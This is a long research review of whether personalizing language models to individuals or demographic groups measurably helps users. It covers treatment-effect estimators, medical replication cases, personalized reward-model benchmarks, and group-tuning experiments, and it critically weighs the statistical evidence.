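The predictions suggest that the tuned model harms a quarter of students and greatly helps another quarter, but the measured benefit is about 3 points in all four quarters. The differences between quarters are consistent with chance (p = 0.73), and a line fitted through the four has a slope of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.28. The study was large enough to have 80% power to detect a true gap of 5 points between the highest and lowest quarters.

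Xu and Yadlowsky define calibration error as the average squared difference between the predicted effect and the true average effect among people with that prediction. In the table, it corresponds to a typical error of about 4.8 points after subtracting the part due to chance in the measured effects. They recommend testing whether the error is below a tolerable limit instead of testing for perfect calibration, because a bad model could easily pass the second test if the study were small.

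Rank-weighted average treatment effects (RATE) measure only whether the predictions put people in the right order. For each top fraction of the ranking, the researcher compares the average effect in that fraction with the average effect across everyone, then takes a weighted average of these differences. A useless ranking gives a RATE of zero. In the table, the top quarter gains 0.6 points more than average and the top half gains 0.15 points less. If the predictions were accurate, the two groups would gain 7 and 4.5 points more than average.

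Finally, a researcher can estimate policy value, the average outcome if everyone followed an assignment rule. Random assignment makes this possible without running a new trial:

value of a rule = average of [Y / P(assigned model)] over all participants, counting Y as 0 where the assigned model differs from the rule's choice

With two equally likely models, this keeps the students whose assignment matched the rule and counts each twice. If a developer withholds the tuned model from the lowest quarter because their predictions are negative, the average gain over the pooled model is (3.9 + 2.2 + 3.7)/4 = 2.45 points, compared with 3.1 when everyone gets the tuned model.

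A single split of the data can produce a favorable result by chance, and a researcher may be tempted to search for such a split. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the analysis over many random splits, take the median p-value and double it.

Predicted differences in benefit often fail these checks. Athey and Wager applied a causal forest to simulated data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, which workshop organizers had based on a real trial of a lesson about learning. The predicted effects varied visibly, but neither a comparison of students above and below the median prediction nor the best-linear-predictor test found significant differences once the analysis accounted for the grouping of students in schools.

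### Whom to remind about financial aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) applies these estimators to a field experiment on more than 53,000 community college students in New York. In 2017 and 2018, the nonprofit ideas42 and the City University of New York randomly chose students to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal aid applications. The others received only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share of students who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

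A causal forest detected modest variation in the reminders' effects across students. The slopes in the best-linear-predictor test were all significantly above zero, so the forest's predictions were informative, but they ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, and slopes below 1 indicate that the predictions exaggerated the differences between students. Much of the variation depended on whether a student was still enrolled when the reminders went out. Splitting students by enrollment alone separated larger from smaller effects about as well as using the forest to split them into two groups of the same sizes.

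Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should remind if it could contact only half of them. The table shows their 2017 estimates of each selection rule's benefit as a share of the benefit of reminding everyone.

| Half of students who receive reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Random half | 50% |
| Largest effects predicted by the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
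| Largest effects predicted by a simple model of baseline filing | 75% (67–84%) |

Targeting the students who seem most in need, a common practice, did worse here than choosing at random. Reminders worked best on students who were already fairly close to filing. A developer who gave a tuned model only to the users who did worst with the pooled model would also be assuming, without testing it, that the users most in need benefit most.

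The best rule first predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder. It then assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds of filing by the same factor, which makes the effect largest for students with a middling chance of filing. The forest had to estimate a separate pattern of effects from noisy data. In simulations with about 11,000 students, half the original number, the forest fell further behind the simple model unless effects varied a great deal. Most alignment studies with human participants are much smaller than that.

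None of these rules beats reminding everyone. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that reminders discouraged anyone from filing, so variation in their effect matters only if the college has a limited budget. When two versions of a language model cost the same to run, ranking users by how much they gain from one has little value unless some users do better with the other. A positive matching gain requires the same condition.

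### Risk modeling and effect modeling

In 2020, an expert panel published formal guidance on such analyses in medicine, the Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, explain that it aims to give patients estimates that account for several characteristics at once, because subgroup analyses of one characteristic at a time have well-known limits. For example, a patient can be old, female and diabetic, and the results for those three subgroups may conflict.

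The statement distinguishes two approaches. In risk modeling, researchers predict each patient's risk of a bad outcome, group patients by predicted risk, and measure the treatment effect in each group. For example, a drug that cuts everyone's risk of death by a quarter saves 10 lives per hundred among patients with a 40% risk but only 1 per hundred among patients with a 4% risk. In effect modeling, researchers estimate how the treatment effect depends on patients' characteristics, using estimators like those described above. The statement recommends risk modeling whenever a trial finds an overall effect, and effect modeling when researchers already know or strongly suspect which characteristics change the effect.

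Selby and colleagues rated 20 of 23 claims from risk models as credible (87%), compared with 10 of 31 from effect models (32%). This gap is partly a result of the scoring, which favored models that tested few characteristics with prior support. A risk model tests only one, the predicted risk. Kent also co-wrote that review. A more useful finding is that nine of the ten credible effect models had made predictions that held up in a separate population. Effect models that haven't passed such a test can be unstable. Two teams applied causal forests to the same two blood-pressure trials, and only one of them found that effects varied.

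The closest equivalent for a tutor model would be to predict each student's score with the pooled model and measure the benefit of tuning at each level of predicted score. This is a sensible first analysis, and the best rule in the reminder experiment worked on a similar principle. But risk models mostly show who benefits more, which matters in medicine because a low-risk patient may face side effects for almost no gain. They are less likely to reveal a crossover, where tuning helps some students and harms others, that would justify maintaining two models.

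### Do predicted effects carry over to another trial?

Two trials of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes allowed a direct test. An earlier analysis had applied a causal forest to one of them, ACCORD (10,251 patients), producing four subgroups defined by age, body mass index and the hemoglobin glycation index. This index is the difference between a patient's long-term blood sugar reading and the reading predicted from their fasting glucose. Intensive treatment appeared to reduce mortality by 2.3 percentage points among younger, non-obese patients with a low index and to increase it by 3.7 points among patients with a high index.

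Raghavan, Josey and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effects based on causal forests*, applied the same cutoffs to the 1,791 patients in the second trial, VADT. The pattern reversed, with 2.2 points more deaths in the subgroup that should have benefited, which had only 140 patients, and 0.8 points fewer in the one that should have been harmed. The 95% interval for the gap between the subgroups is about −12 to +6 points, which just includes the 6-point gap found in ACCORD. The retest does not support the original claim, but it was too small to refute it.

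Raghavan and colleagues also trained a forest on both trials together and found seven subgroups whose treatment effects were similar in the two trials. Edward, Josey and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events*, did the same for heart attacks and strokes. One of their eight subgroups, containing a tenth of the patients, had a statistically significant benefit in each trial. Neither analysis is an independent replication, because each used the same data to define the subgroups and to estimate their effects.

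In the largest recent test, *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. None gave consistently reliable predictions, either for held-out patients from the same trial or for patients in the other trial. One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, is calculated by pairing similar patients from opposite arms and counting how often the pairs with more observed benefit also had more predicted benefit. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A T-learner using random forests scored 0.97 on its training data and 0.49 on held-out patients. None of the 17 methods scored above 0.53 on held-out patients in the main analysis.

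Chen and colleagues acknowledge that aspirin's effect may hardly vary between stroke patients, in which case no method could have predicted the variation. In their simulations, several of the simpler methods succeeded when effects did vary and the model had the right form. The trials are therefore strong evidence that a wide spread of predictions does not by itself prove that effects vary, but weaker evidence that the methods would miss real variation.

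Other retests have gone better. Selby and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient on a ventilator will do better with a lower or higher oxygen target. Previous trials had found no overall difference between the targets. The model's predictions, based on one trial, held up in a second (p = 0.02 for the interaction), and each target was better for some patients. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* grouped patients with this kidney disease into thirds by their predicted benefit from steroids. The estimated benefit differed across the thirds in two cohorts.

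Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies*, found more mixed results in a trial of the painkiller Vioxx. Eighteen estimators predicted treatment effects poorly across all patients, but in the groups with the most extreme predictions, the effect differed from the average in held-out data. A second, smaller trial gave some further support for the subgroups they built from these predictions.

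A ranking of people by predicted benefit can replicate in new trials and still produce a bad rule for assigning treatment. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* used data on 1,589 people in five trials of three online therapy programs to train and test a model. The model consistently ranked patients by benefit in trials it had not been trained on. But withholding therapy from those with low predicted benefit made outcomes worse overall, as would be expected if most of them still gained something from it.

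### What an alignment study would need

To use these methods, an alignment study needs to randomly assign each user a model version, measure users' covariates beforehand, and record an outcome that matters to them. In the tutor example, researchers could randomly assign students to the pooled, A-tuned or B-tuned model. Before the first session, they would record each student's age, first language, preferred style of explanation and pretest score. At the end of term, students would take a test without the model's help.

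Covariates need to be measured before students are assigned a model version. The number of messages a student sends may predict who benefits, but the model version can affect that number, so a comparison among students who sent equally many messages would no longer be randomized.

Estimating the matching gain from these data requires no machine learning, because the rule "give each group its own model" is fixed in advance. If each version had a one-in-three chance of assignment, the researchers would keep the students who happened to get their matched model, give each a weight of three, and compare their average outcome with the averages for the three versions. The CATE estimators can then show whether another characteristic would be a better basis for choosing each student's model than the group label. If the benefit of a model tuned to older students depends on how much a student already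 knows, a pretest would be a better guide than age, just as enrollment was a simple guide to who responded to the reminders.

It is unclear whether any study has applied these estimators to personalized language models. Some of the alignment studies described earlier lack the necessary data. For example, Gopinadh and colleagues simulated their raters, and tests of reward-model accuracy do not randomly assign people to models.

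## Tests on stored preference data

Researchers usually test personalized alignment methods on choices that people have already made between pairs of responses. The method learns from some of a user's choices and predicts the rest. The share it predicts correctly is the reward-model accuracy described in the first section, and guessing would score 50%. Some studies test on new prompts from users who appeared in training. Others test on users who did not appear in training and give the method only a few choices from each, which is closer to what a developer faces when someone signs up.

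Predicting choices well is good evidence that preferences differ but weak evidence that anyone would be better off with a personalized model, because no user in such a test reads anything the personalized model writes. Suppose half of users prefer a short, vague answer to a long, precise one, and the other half prefer the reverse. A personalized reward model could predict every choice correctly, yet both halves might prefer a short, precise answer to either of those.

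### How the methods use a person's choices

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, including a pooled reward model. The most direct personalized method trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone. This takes a lot of data per person, so most other methods also learn from what users have in common.

One way to personalize a single reward model is to give it an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit that user's choices. In the version Dong and colleagues tested, the model is also trained to predict every choice using one generic embedding, so it learns what people like in general as well as what each person likes.

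Another approach, which other researchers have used, is to learn K scoring functions that all users share, called reward bases, and give each user a weight for each function:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u)r₁(x, y) + … + w_K(u)r_K(x, y)

One function might reward brevity, and another might reward technical detail. The developer only has to estimate K weights for a new user, which takes far fewer choices than training a new reward model.

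In variational preference learning, a second network, called an encoder, estimates a user's tastes from their past choices, and the reward model uses that estimate to score responses. Group preference optimization trains a small network on many users to predict some of a person's choices from a few of their other choices, so it can handle a new user without retraining. The last method needs no training. It retrieves the user's past choices on the most similar prompts and adds them to the language model's prompt as examples.

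### Room for personalization

Dong and colleagues argue that how much personalization can help depends on the dataset as well as the method. They define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the highest accuracy possible given how consistently each person chooses.

A simple case shows how disagreement and consistency combine. For one pair of responses, suppose that a share m of users, at least half, favor the same response, and that each user picks their own favorite with probability c. A perfect personalized model predicts a choice correctly with probability c. A pooled model that always predicts the majority's favorite is correct with probability mc + (1 − m)(1 − c). Subtracting gives

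room = (1 − m)(2c − 1)

If 70% of users favor the same response and people pick their favorite 90% of the time, personalization can improve the accuracy of predicting their choices by at most 24 percentage points over a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. If people pick their favorite only 70% of the time, the maximum gain falls to 12 points. Personalization can't improve accuracy if everybody agrees or if people choose at random.

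Unlike synthetic users, who can be perfectly consistent, people sometimes change their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called the response much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

This figure puts a rough ceiling on how accurately any method can predict choices. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two choices were independent, the probability c of the more likely choice would satisfy c² + (1 − c)² = 0.68, so the ceiling would be 80%. If some choices were certain and the rest were coin flips, the ceiling would be 68%. With so few comparisons, the measured 68% is uncertain by at least 10 points in either direction.

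Removing a few careless raters would probably not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much annotators' judgments varied within a theme and found that annotators ranged continuously from more to less consistent, with no separate group of bad ones.

### Large gains for synthetic users, small gains for people

Dong and colleagues used three datasets. P-SOUPS contains responses written to suit opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and its users are synthetic personas with those preferences. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used those from the five most active annotators. The table shows accuracy with the largest training sets.

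| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pooled model | Individual models | User embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 synthetic | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 synthetic | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 5 human | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report gaps of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree. But the P-SOUPS dataset has that disagreement built in, so a pooled model can hardly do better than chance. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human users, the best personalized method beat the pooled model by 4 points, and individual reward models did slightly worse than the pooled model. A general-purpose reward model with no training on the dataset scored 65%.

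Differences between people also explain little of the remaining error on TL;DR. Each annotator agreed with the majority vote 81–87% of the time. These figures are probably too high, since an annotator's own vote counts toward the majority, but they suggest that a single model that always predicted the majority vote would have beaten every method in the study. Better pooled models might therefore improve accuracy more than personalization would.

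Accuracy also varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. In Personal-LLM, one synthetic user disagreed with the majority on about two thirds of pairs. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, user embeddings 57% and an individual reward model 71%. For two other users, individual models were less accurate than the pooled one (80% and 77%, against 82% for both). Group preference optimization reached 81% for the minority user but 46% for another user, for whom the pooled model reached 82%.

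Dong and colleagues also report a "personalization tax" of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Their results suggest that personalization is not the cause. On P-SOUPS, accuracy on the safety test fell from 92% to 82% with individual reward models, but it fell further, to 70%, with the pooled model trained on the same data.

### PRISM and the pooled baseline

The PRISM dataset allows a more realistic test. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with various language models and rated the responses. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, extracted 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 of these participants, or about 19 per person. Participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same pair of responses. Researchers therefore cannot directly measure how much participants disagree, or easily separate differences in taste from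 differences in what people ask about.

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained several personalized methods on PRISM and tested them on 139 new users. The best personalized method, PReF, which uses shared reward bases, scored 74.3%, below the pooled reward model's 77.9%.

That comparison used only one test choice per user. The 3.6-point gap is five choices out of 139, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On all the test choices from the same users, the pooled model scored 64.5% and the best personalized method scored 62.7%. Personalization therefore did not measurably improve accuracy, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

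The lower figures are also more typical of PRISM. In *PEBS*, a larger pooled model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 new users, and an ordinary fine-tuned reward model scored about 63% on a version of the dataset used in *P-GenRM* (2026). If PRISM users were as consistent as the ten people who repeated their choices, the highest achievable accuracy would be between 68% and 80%. Better pooled models and personalization together could then improve on the 64.0% by at most 4 to 16 points.

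Personalized methods beat the pooled model on the version of TL;DR that Rezk and colleagues used, with the best one scoring 87.0% against 73.7%. But this version had simple two-way differences in style and about 2,100 choices per training user, compared with 22 in PRISM.

### From predicting choices to writing responses

A developer needs a reward model that improves what the language model writes. Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, in which the language model generates several candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) and the reward model helps choose between them. Each token's score is its log-probability under the language model plus a multiple of its reward. They measured policy accuracy, the share of test pairs in which this combined score is higher for the response the user chose.

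Reward-model accuracy was a poor guide to policy accuracy. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. On TL;DR it was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, so the two measures put 54% to 66% of pairs of methods in the same order. On PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. With only about eight methods to rank, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a much stronger relationship. Still, a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On TL;DR, one simple personalized method had a reward-model accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50–55%.

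Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that somebody else wrote. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a language model reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title in its author's style. They compared each generated title with the author's real one using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. The table shows results for the largest model they tested, with 7 billion parameters.

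| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Word overlap with real title |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85% | 46.0 |
| LoRe (personalized reward bases) | 66% | 46.0 |
| Random examples from the author | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples from the author | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward model was about 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but their titles were equally close to the real ones. Retrieved examples did best, except with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, where they scored below both reward models and slightly below using no examples.

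This result seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that retrieved examples predicted choices no better than chance. But Dong and colleagues gave an older 7-billion-parameter model three examples and asked it which response the user would prefer, while Rezk and colleagues gave newer models eight examples and asked them to write a title. A model may be able to imitate examples without being able to infer a preference from them.

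Pref-LaMP is also a narrow test of personal taste. The pooled model reached 85% without any information about the author, probably because one title often fitted the abstract better. Retrieved examples may help by supplying the right technical terms. The comparison didn't include a test with titles by a different author, which would show how much of the 3-point gain over the reward models depends on having the right person's examples.

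Reward models also overstated how much their guidance improved the titles. Rezk and colleagues used each model to compare titles generated with and without its guidance. The model for one pooled method, GenARM, rated the guided titles better almost 100% of the time, although they overlapped slightly less with the real titles than the unguided ones did.

### Why other studies report gains

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. The PReF paper reported gains on PRISM, but its method needs many users to judge the same pair. Rezk and colleagues found that the paper had replaced the original choices with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 50 users for each of 1,809 pairs. Simulated users are probably much more consistent than people, which would raise c in the formula above and increase the possible gain from personalization. Rezk and colleagues also say that LoRe's released code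 does not reproduce its published PRISM results, because of problems in its data preparation.

Their own versions may have put these methods at a disadvantage, though. They rebuilt PReF to score single responses and left out the pretrained reward model that LoRe's developers had used on more complex datasets. Their results are strong evidence that the published gains are fragile, but weaker evidence that no version of these methods works on PRISM.

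Other studies select prompts and responses on which people are likely to differ. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from 723 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two models. The benchmark includes only prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalization and response pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. This is a sensible way to compare personalized methods, but it overstates the gain in ordinary use. For example, if a quarter of all pairs are contested, and personalization adds 8 points of accuracy on those and nothing on the rest, the average gain is 2 points.

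A gain can also come from a task that has little to do with what users prefer to read. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies reinforcement learning to compare a response's reward with the past average for the user's group. The standard method compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. When the model had to pick which of four movies a person watched next, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. In another test, the "groups" were star ratings of book reviews rather than groups of people.

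### When individual tastes are learnable

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites these conflicting results as a reason to ask when personalization can work in theory. It assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, as in the formula for reward bases, and that the learner must discover both the features and the weights. It measures regret, the reward users lose when they don't get their best response.

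The central condition is user diversity, meaning that weights vary across users in every direction that could change which response is best. If everyone weighs brevity and technical detail in the same proportion, the learner can infer from their choices only how much they like the combination, not how much they like each feature. If λ is a user's list of weights, a sufficient condition is that the average of λλᵀ across users has full rank.

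Kang proves that when the diversity condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When the condition fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For stored data, the number of choices needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε) when users are diverse enough.

The proofs assume that each user's tastes are stable and that, for each user and prompt, the best response beats the next-best by a minimum margin. The only tests are simulations. In one with ten users, regret leveled off within 200,000 rounds. That is 20,000 choices per user, about a thousand times as many as a typical PRISM participant made. Kang did not check whether PRISM users meet the condition, so the theory cannot yet explain why personalized methods failed there. Diversity makes tastes learnable, but learning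 them may add little, since a pooled model may already serve most people well.

### Do people rank models differently?

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with a statistical fit of the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that updates scores after every comparison. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

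Much of this variation could be noise. Users had to have at least 25 votes and averaged 59 different prompts. Since each vote involves two models, 59 votes give each of the 20 models about six appearances, and a win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 points. Suppose that all users have identical tastes and that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected correlation between a personal ranking and the true one is then about

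√(15² / (15² + 20²)) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.43, the average that Gârbacea and colleagues found with Elo ratings. The correlation of 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores is harder to explain by noise alone, but both correlations come from the same votes. Real differences in taste should lower both, so the large gap between them suggests a problem with fitting Bradley–Terry scores to so few votes.

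A split-half test would help to settle whether the differences between users' model rankings are real. Researchers would rank the models twice for each user, using a different half of the votes each time, and check whether the two rankings agree better with each other than with other people's rankings. Gârbacea and colleagues report no such test, but they found that users' topics and writing style predicted their Elo scores for the models with 35% less error than a simple average, and their Bradley–Terry scores with 12% less. That would be evidence of real differences, but they measured the error on 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's design.

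### Estimating the gain from matching

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) came closest to estimating a matching gain from stored choices. They used 128,317 votes from the same website, now called Arena, to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how widely those tastes vary. They then simulated users with tastes drawn from these estimates. Their baseline gave every user Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average, which is the right comparison for a matching gain.

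Choosing the best of ten models' responses for each prompt, based on the average user's tastes, beat the baseline 54% of the time. Using each simulated user's own tastes raised this to 65%. Part of the benefit came from having ten responses to choose from, since picking among ten responses from Gemini alone, with the same knowledge of the user, achieved about two thirds of the gain. Assigning each user one model for all prompts won 55% of the time with perfect knowledge of their tastes, and 53% with tastes learned from 40 choices.

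Instructions describing the user's tastes worked better. Gemini's responses with these instructions beat the baseline 68% of the time, but gave no benefit on average when scored with a different user's tastes. Most tests on stored data lack this comparison between matched and mismatched users. However, 42% of the gain over a fresh response without instructions came from how users value links, and a link counts toward the score whether or not it works.

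All of these win rates are predictions, because Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes. Their model treats every vote as independent, so it can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants, such as a table today and plain text tomorrow. The simulation gives each user fixed tastes, which overstates the gain if much of the variation is temporary. It could also understate the gain, because the model treats any preference it doesn't measure as random. Fradkin and colleagues suggest collecting repeated choices from the same users over a longer period, which would show how much of the variation lasts.

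## Experiments on models tuned to demographic groups

Several recent experiments adapted models to groups or personal profiles and examined how the models behaved, rather than only predicting stored choices. In these experiments, no group's members were asked whether they preferred the model made for them.

### Own group or any group?

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, ran the most informative of these experiments. They took questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey, and divided the respondents into 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model rewrote each question as a casual chat message and wrote replies that each argued for one answer option. For each group, the preferred reply argued for the answer its members chose most often, and the rejected reply argued for another option.

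Zhao and colleagues then adapted four open models, all small by current standards, to each of 13 groups. They applied three methods separately: a one-line description of the user in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and DPO on the preferred and rejected replies. This produced 156 adapted versions. Groups in the same category, such as the three income groups, had the same training questions and number of examples, so the amount of data can't explain differences between them.

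The test used 265 questions held out from training. A version matched its group on a question if it gave the highest probability to replies arguing for the group's most common answer. On average, the unmodified models matched on 40% of questions, compared with 41% after prompting, 45% after supervised fine-tuning and 47% after DPO.

This increase could occur without the models learning anything specific to their groups, because tuning might make any model favor widely held opinions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran an own-versus-other test. For questions on which two groups in the same category had different most common answers, they checked how often each group's matched and mismatched models chose that group's answer. The fourth column below, calculated from the two before it, shows what the average match rate would be if both groups used the same tuned model.

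| Method | Matched model | Mismatched model | Same model for both groups | Significant differences (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29.1% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 |
| Prompting | 30.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% | 34.0% | 12 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 34.3% | 16 |

The last column counts combinations of a base model and a category. With DPO, the matched rate rose by 11.5 points while the mismatched rate fell slightly, so the models learned something specific to their groups. But part of the gain was general. If both groups used the same DPO model, they would match 5.2 points more often than with the unmodified model, and giving each group its own model adds another 6.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning produced almost the same general gain, so DPO's advantage over it came almost entirely from giving each group its own model.

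After DPO, the gap between matched and mismatched models was largest for political leaning (27 points) and smallest for marital status (7 points). Each of the 13 groups did better with its own model, though for middle-income and previously married people the gap was about 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

These figures are the closest thing so far to a matching gain for tuned models, but they cover only questions on which the groups disagree, where matching can help most. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a pooled model on all the groups' answers. When two groups have different modal answers, a single model can match only one of them on each question, so it can't average more than 50% across the two. A good pooled model could still beat the 40.6% that matching achieved.

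### Unequal gains

On the full set of test questions, DPO raised every group's match rate, but by very different amounts. The rate rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats, from 35% to 42% for Republicans, from 39% to 48% for women, and from 41% to 44% for men.

To check how much these gaps depended on the particular questions, Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times. Three of the 11 gaps had a 95% interval that excluded zero:

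- Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans (1.3 to 11.4).
- Women gained 6.3 points more than men (2.5 to 9.9).
- People who had never married gained 3.6 points more than people who were married or living with a partner (0.1 to 6.7).

None of the six gaps between education or income groups was statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues did not correct for testing 11 gaps, and only the gender gap would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

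The intervals also don't account for randomness in training, because each tuned version came from a single run with one seed. The political and gender gaps had the same direction in all four base models, so a single lucky run probably doesn't explain them. But all four were trained on the same artificial replies, so any quirk in those replies would affect them all.

A group may gain less because its answers were further from the base model's or because its members agreed less with each other, so a smaller gain doesn't mean the method treated the group unfairly. Zhao and colleagues suggest training on randomly formed groups to help separate such explanations from the effect of the demographic label.

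The most common answer is also a crude description of a group. If 40% of Republicans choose one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, a model that always argues for the first counts as correct, even though most Republicans chose a different answer. More importantly, people who hold an opinion may not want an assistant to argue for it. A Republican who asks about gun laws may want to hear both sides, and the study didn't measure what users wanted.

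### Groups that were missing from training

A developer cannot collect data on every combination of age, religion and ethnicity, so it would help if a model could infer a combined group's values from data on each trait separately. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested this using 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They formed 98 subgroups, each defined by one or two traits from sex, age, ethnicity and religion.

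Tan and colleagues call these subgroups "statistically significant", meaning only that each had at least 30 respondents. They did not test whether the subgroups' values differed, so they had no p-values to correct for multiple comparisons.

Some of the differences between modal answers are therefore probably noise. Tan and colleagues argue against this by showing that the modal answer's lead over the runner-up was unrelated to subgroup size. But a lead of the same size is much less certain in a small subgroup. If 30% of people choose one answer and 25% choose another, the 5-point lead has a standard error of about 14 points with 30 respondents and 3 points with 500.

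Researchers fine-tuned seven open models to predict the modal answers of 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which were new combinations of demographic traits, such as Indian Hindus or Malays aged 35–44. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, and individual models gained 3 to 36 percentage points. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because the models had already trained on the same 214 questions. Many of the new groups also consisted of almost the same people as the old ones. The training groups included 525 Buddhists, and the test groups included 517 Chinese Buddhists. Similarly, 109 of the 111 Hindus were Indian Hindus. On 49 of the questions, the most common answer was the same in every subgroup. A model could improve a lot by memorizing the most common answer to each question and ignoring the persona. To rule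 this out, Tan and colleagues would have needed a pooled baseline or an own-versus-other test.

Fine-tuning had much less effect on longer answers, in which the models explained their views in ordinary prose. A judge model compared the values expressed in these answers with those in GPT-4.1's answers. Fine-tuning raised the models' average win rate by 2.2 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning widened the disparity between subgroups in the size of model errors, but this depends on how one measures disparity. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the highest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the lowest from 0.232 to 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. It grew only as a share of the highest error, from 26% to 33%, because errors had fallen for every group.

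### Training on a group's ratings

Ratings of a model's responses are closer to developers' usual training data than survey opinions are. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did. Conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively.

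Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven base models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' responses. The table shows the differences pooled over the seven models.

| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
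| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

These differences are small, about 3 to 5 percentage points. In another of their experiments, tuning on all the toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no tuning, about seven times the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. Replacing the separate ratings with a majority vote reduced that improvement by 0.084, so the method of combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender.

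The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ali and colleagues chose the main outcome for each contrast after seeing which ratings differed between the groups. If the women in the sample happened to be stricter than women in general, that could explain both why the researchers chose toxicity and why the models differed on it. Using seven base models doesn't solve this problem, because all of them learned from the same raters. The p-values show that models reliably learn the differences between these raters' judgments, but not that a new sample of raters would differ in the same way.

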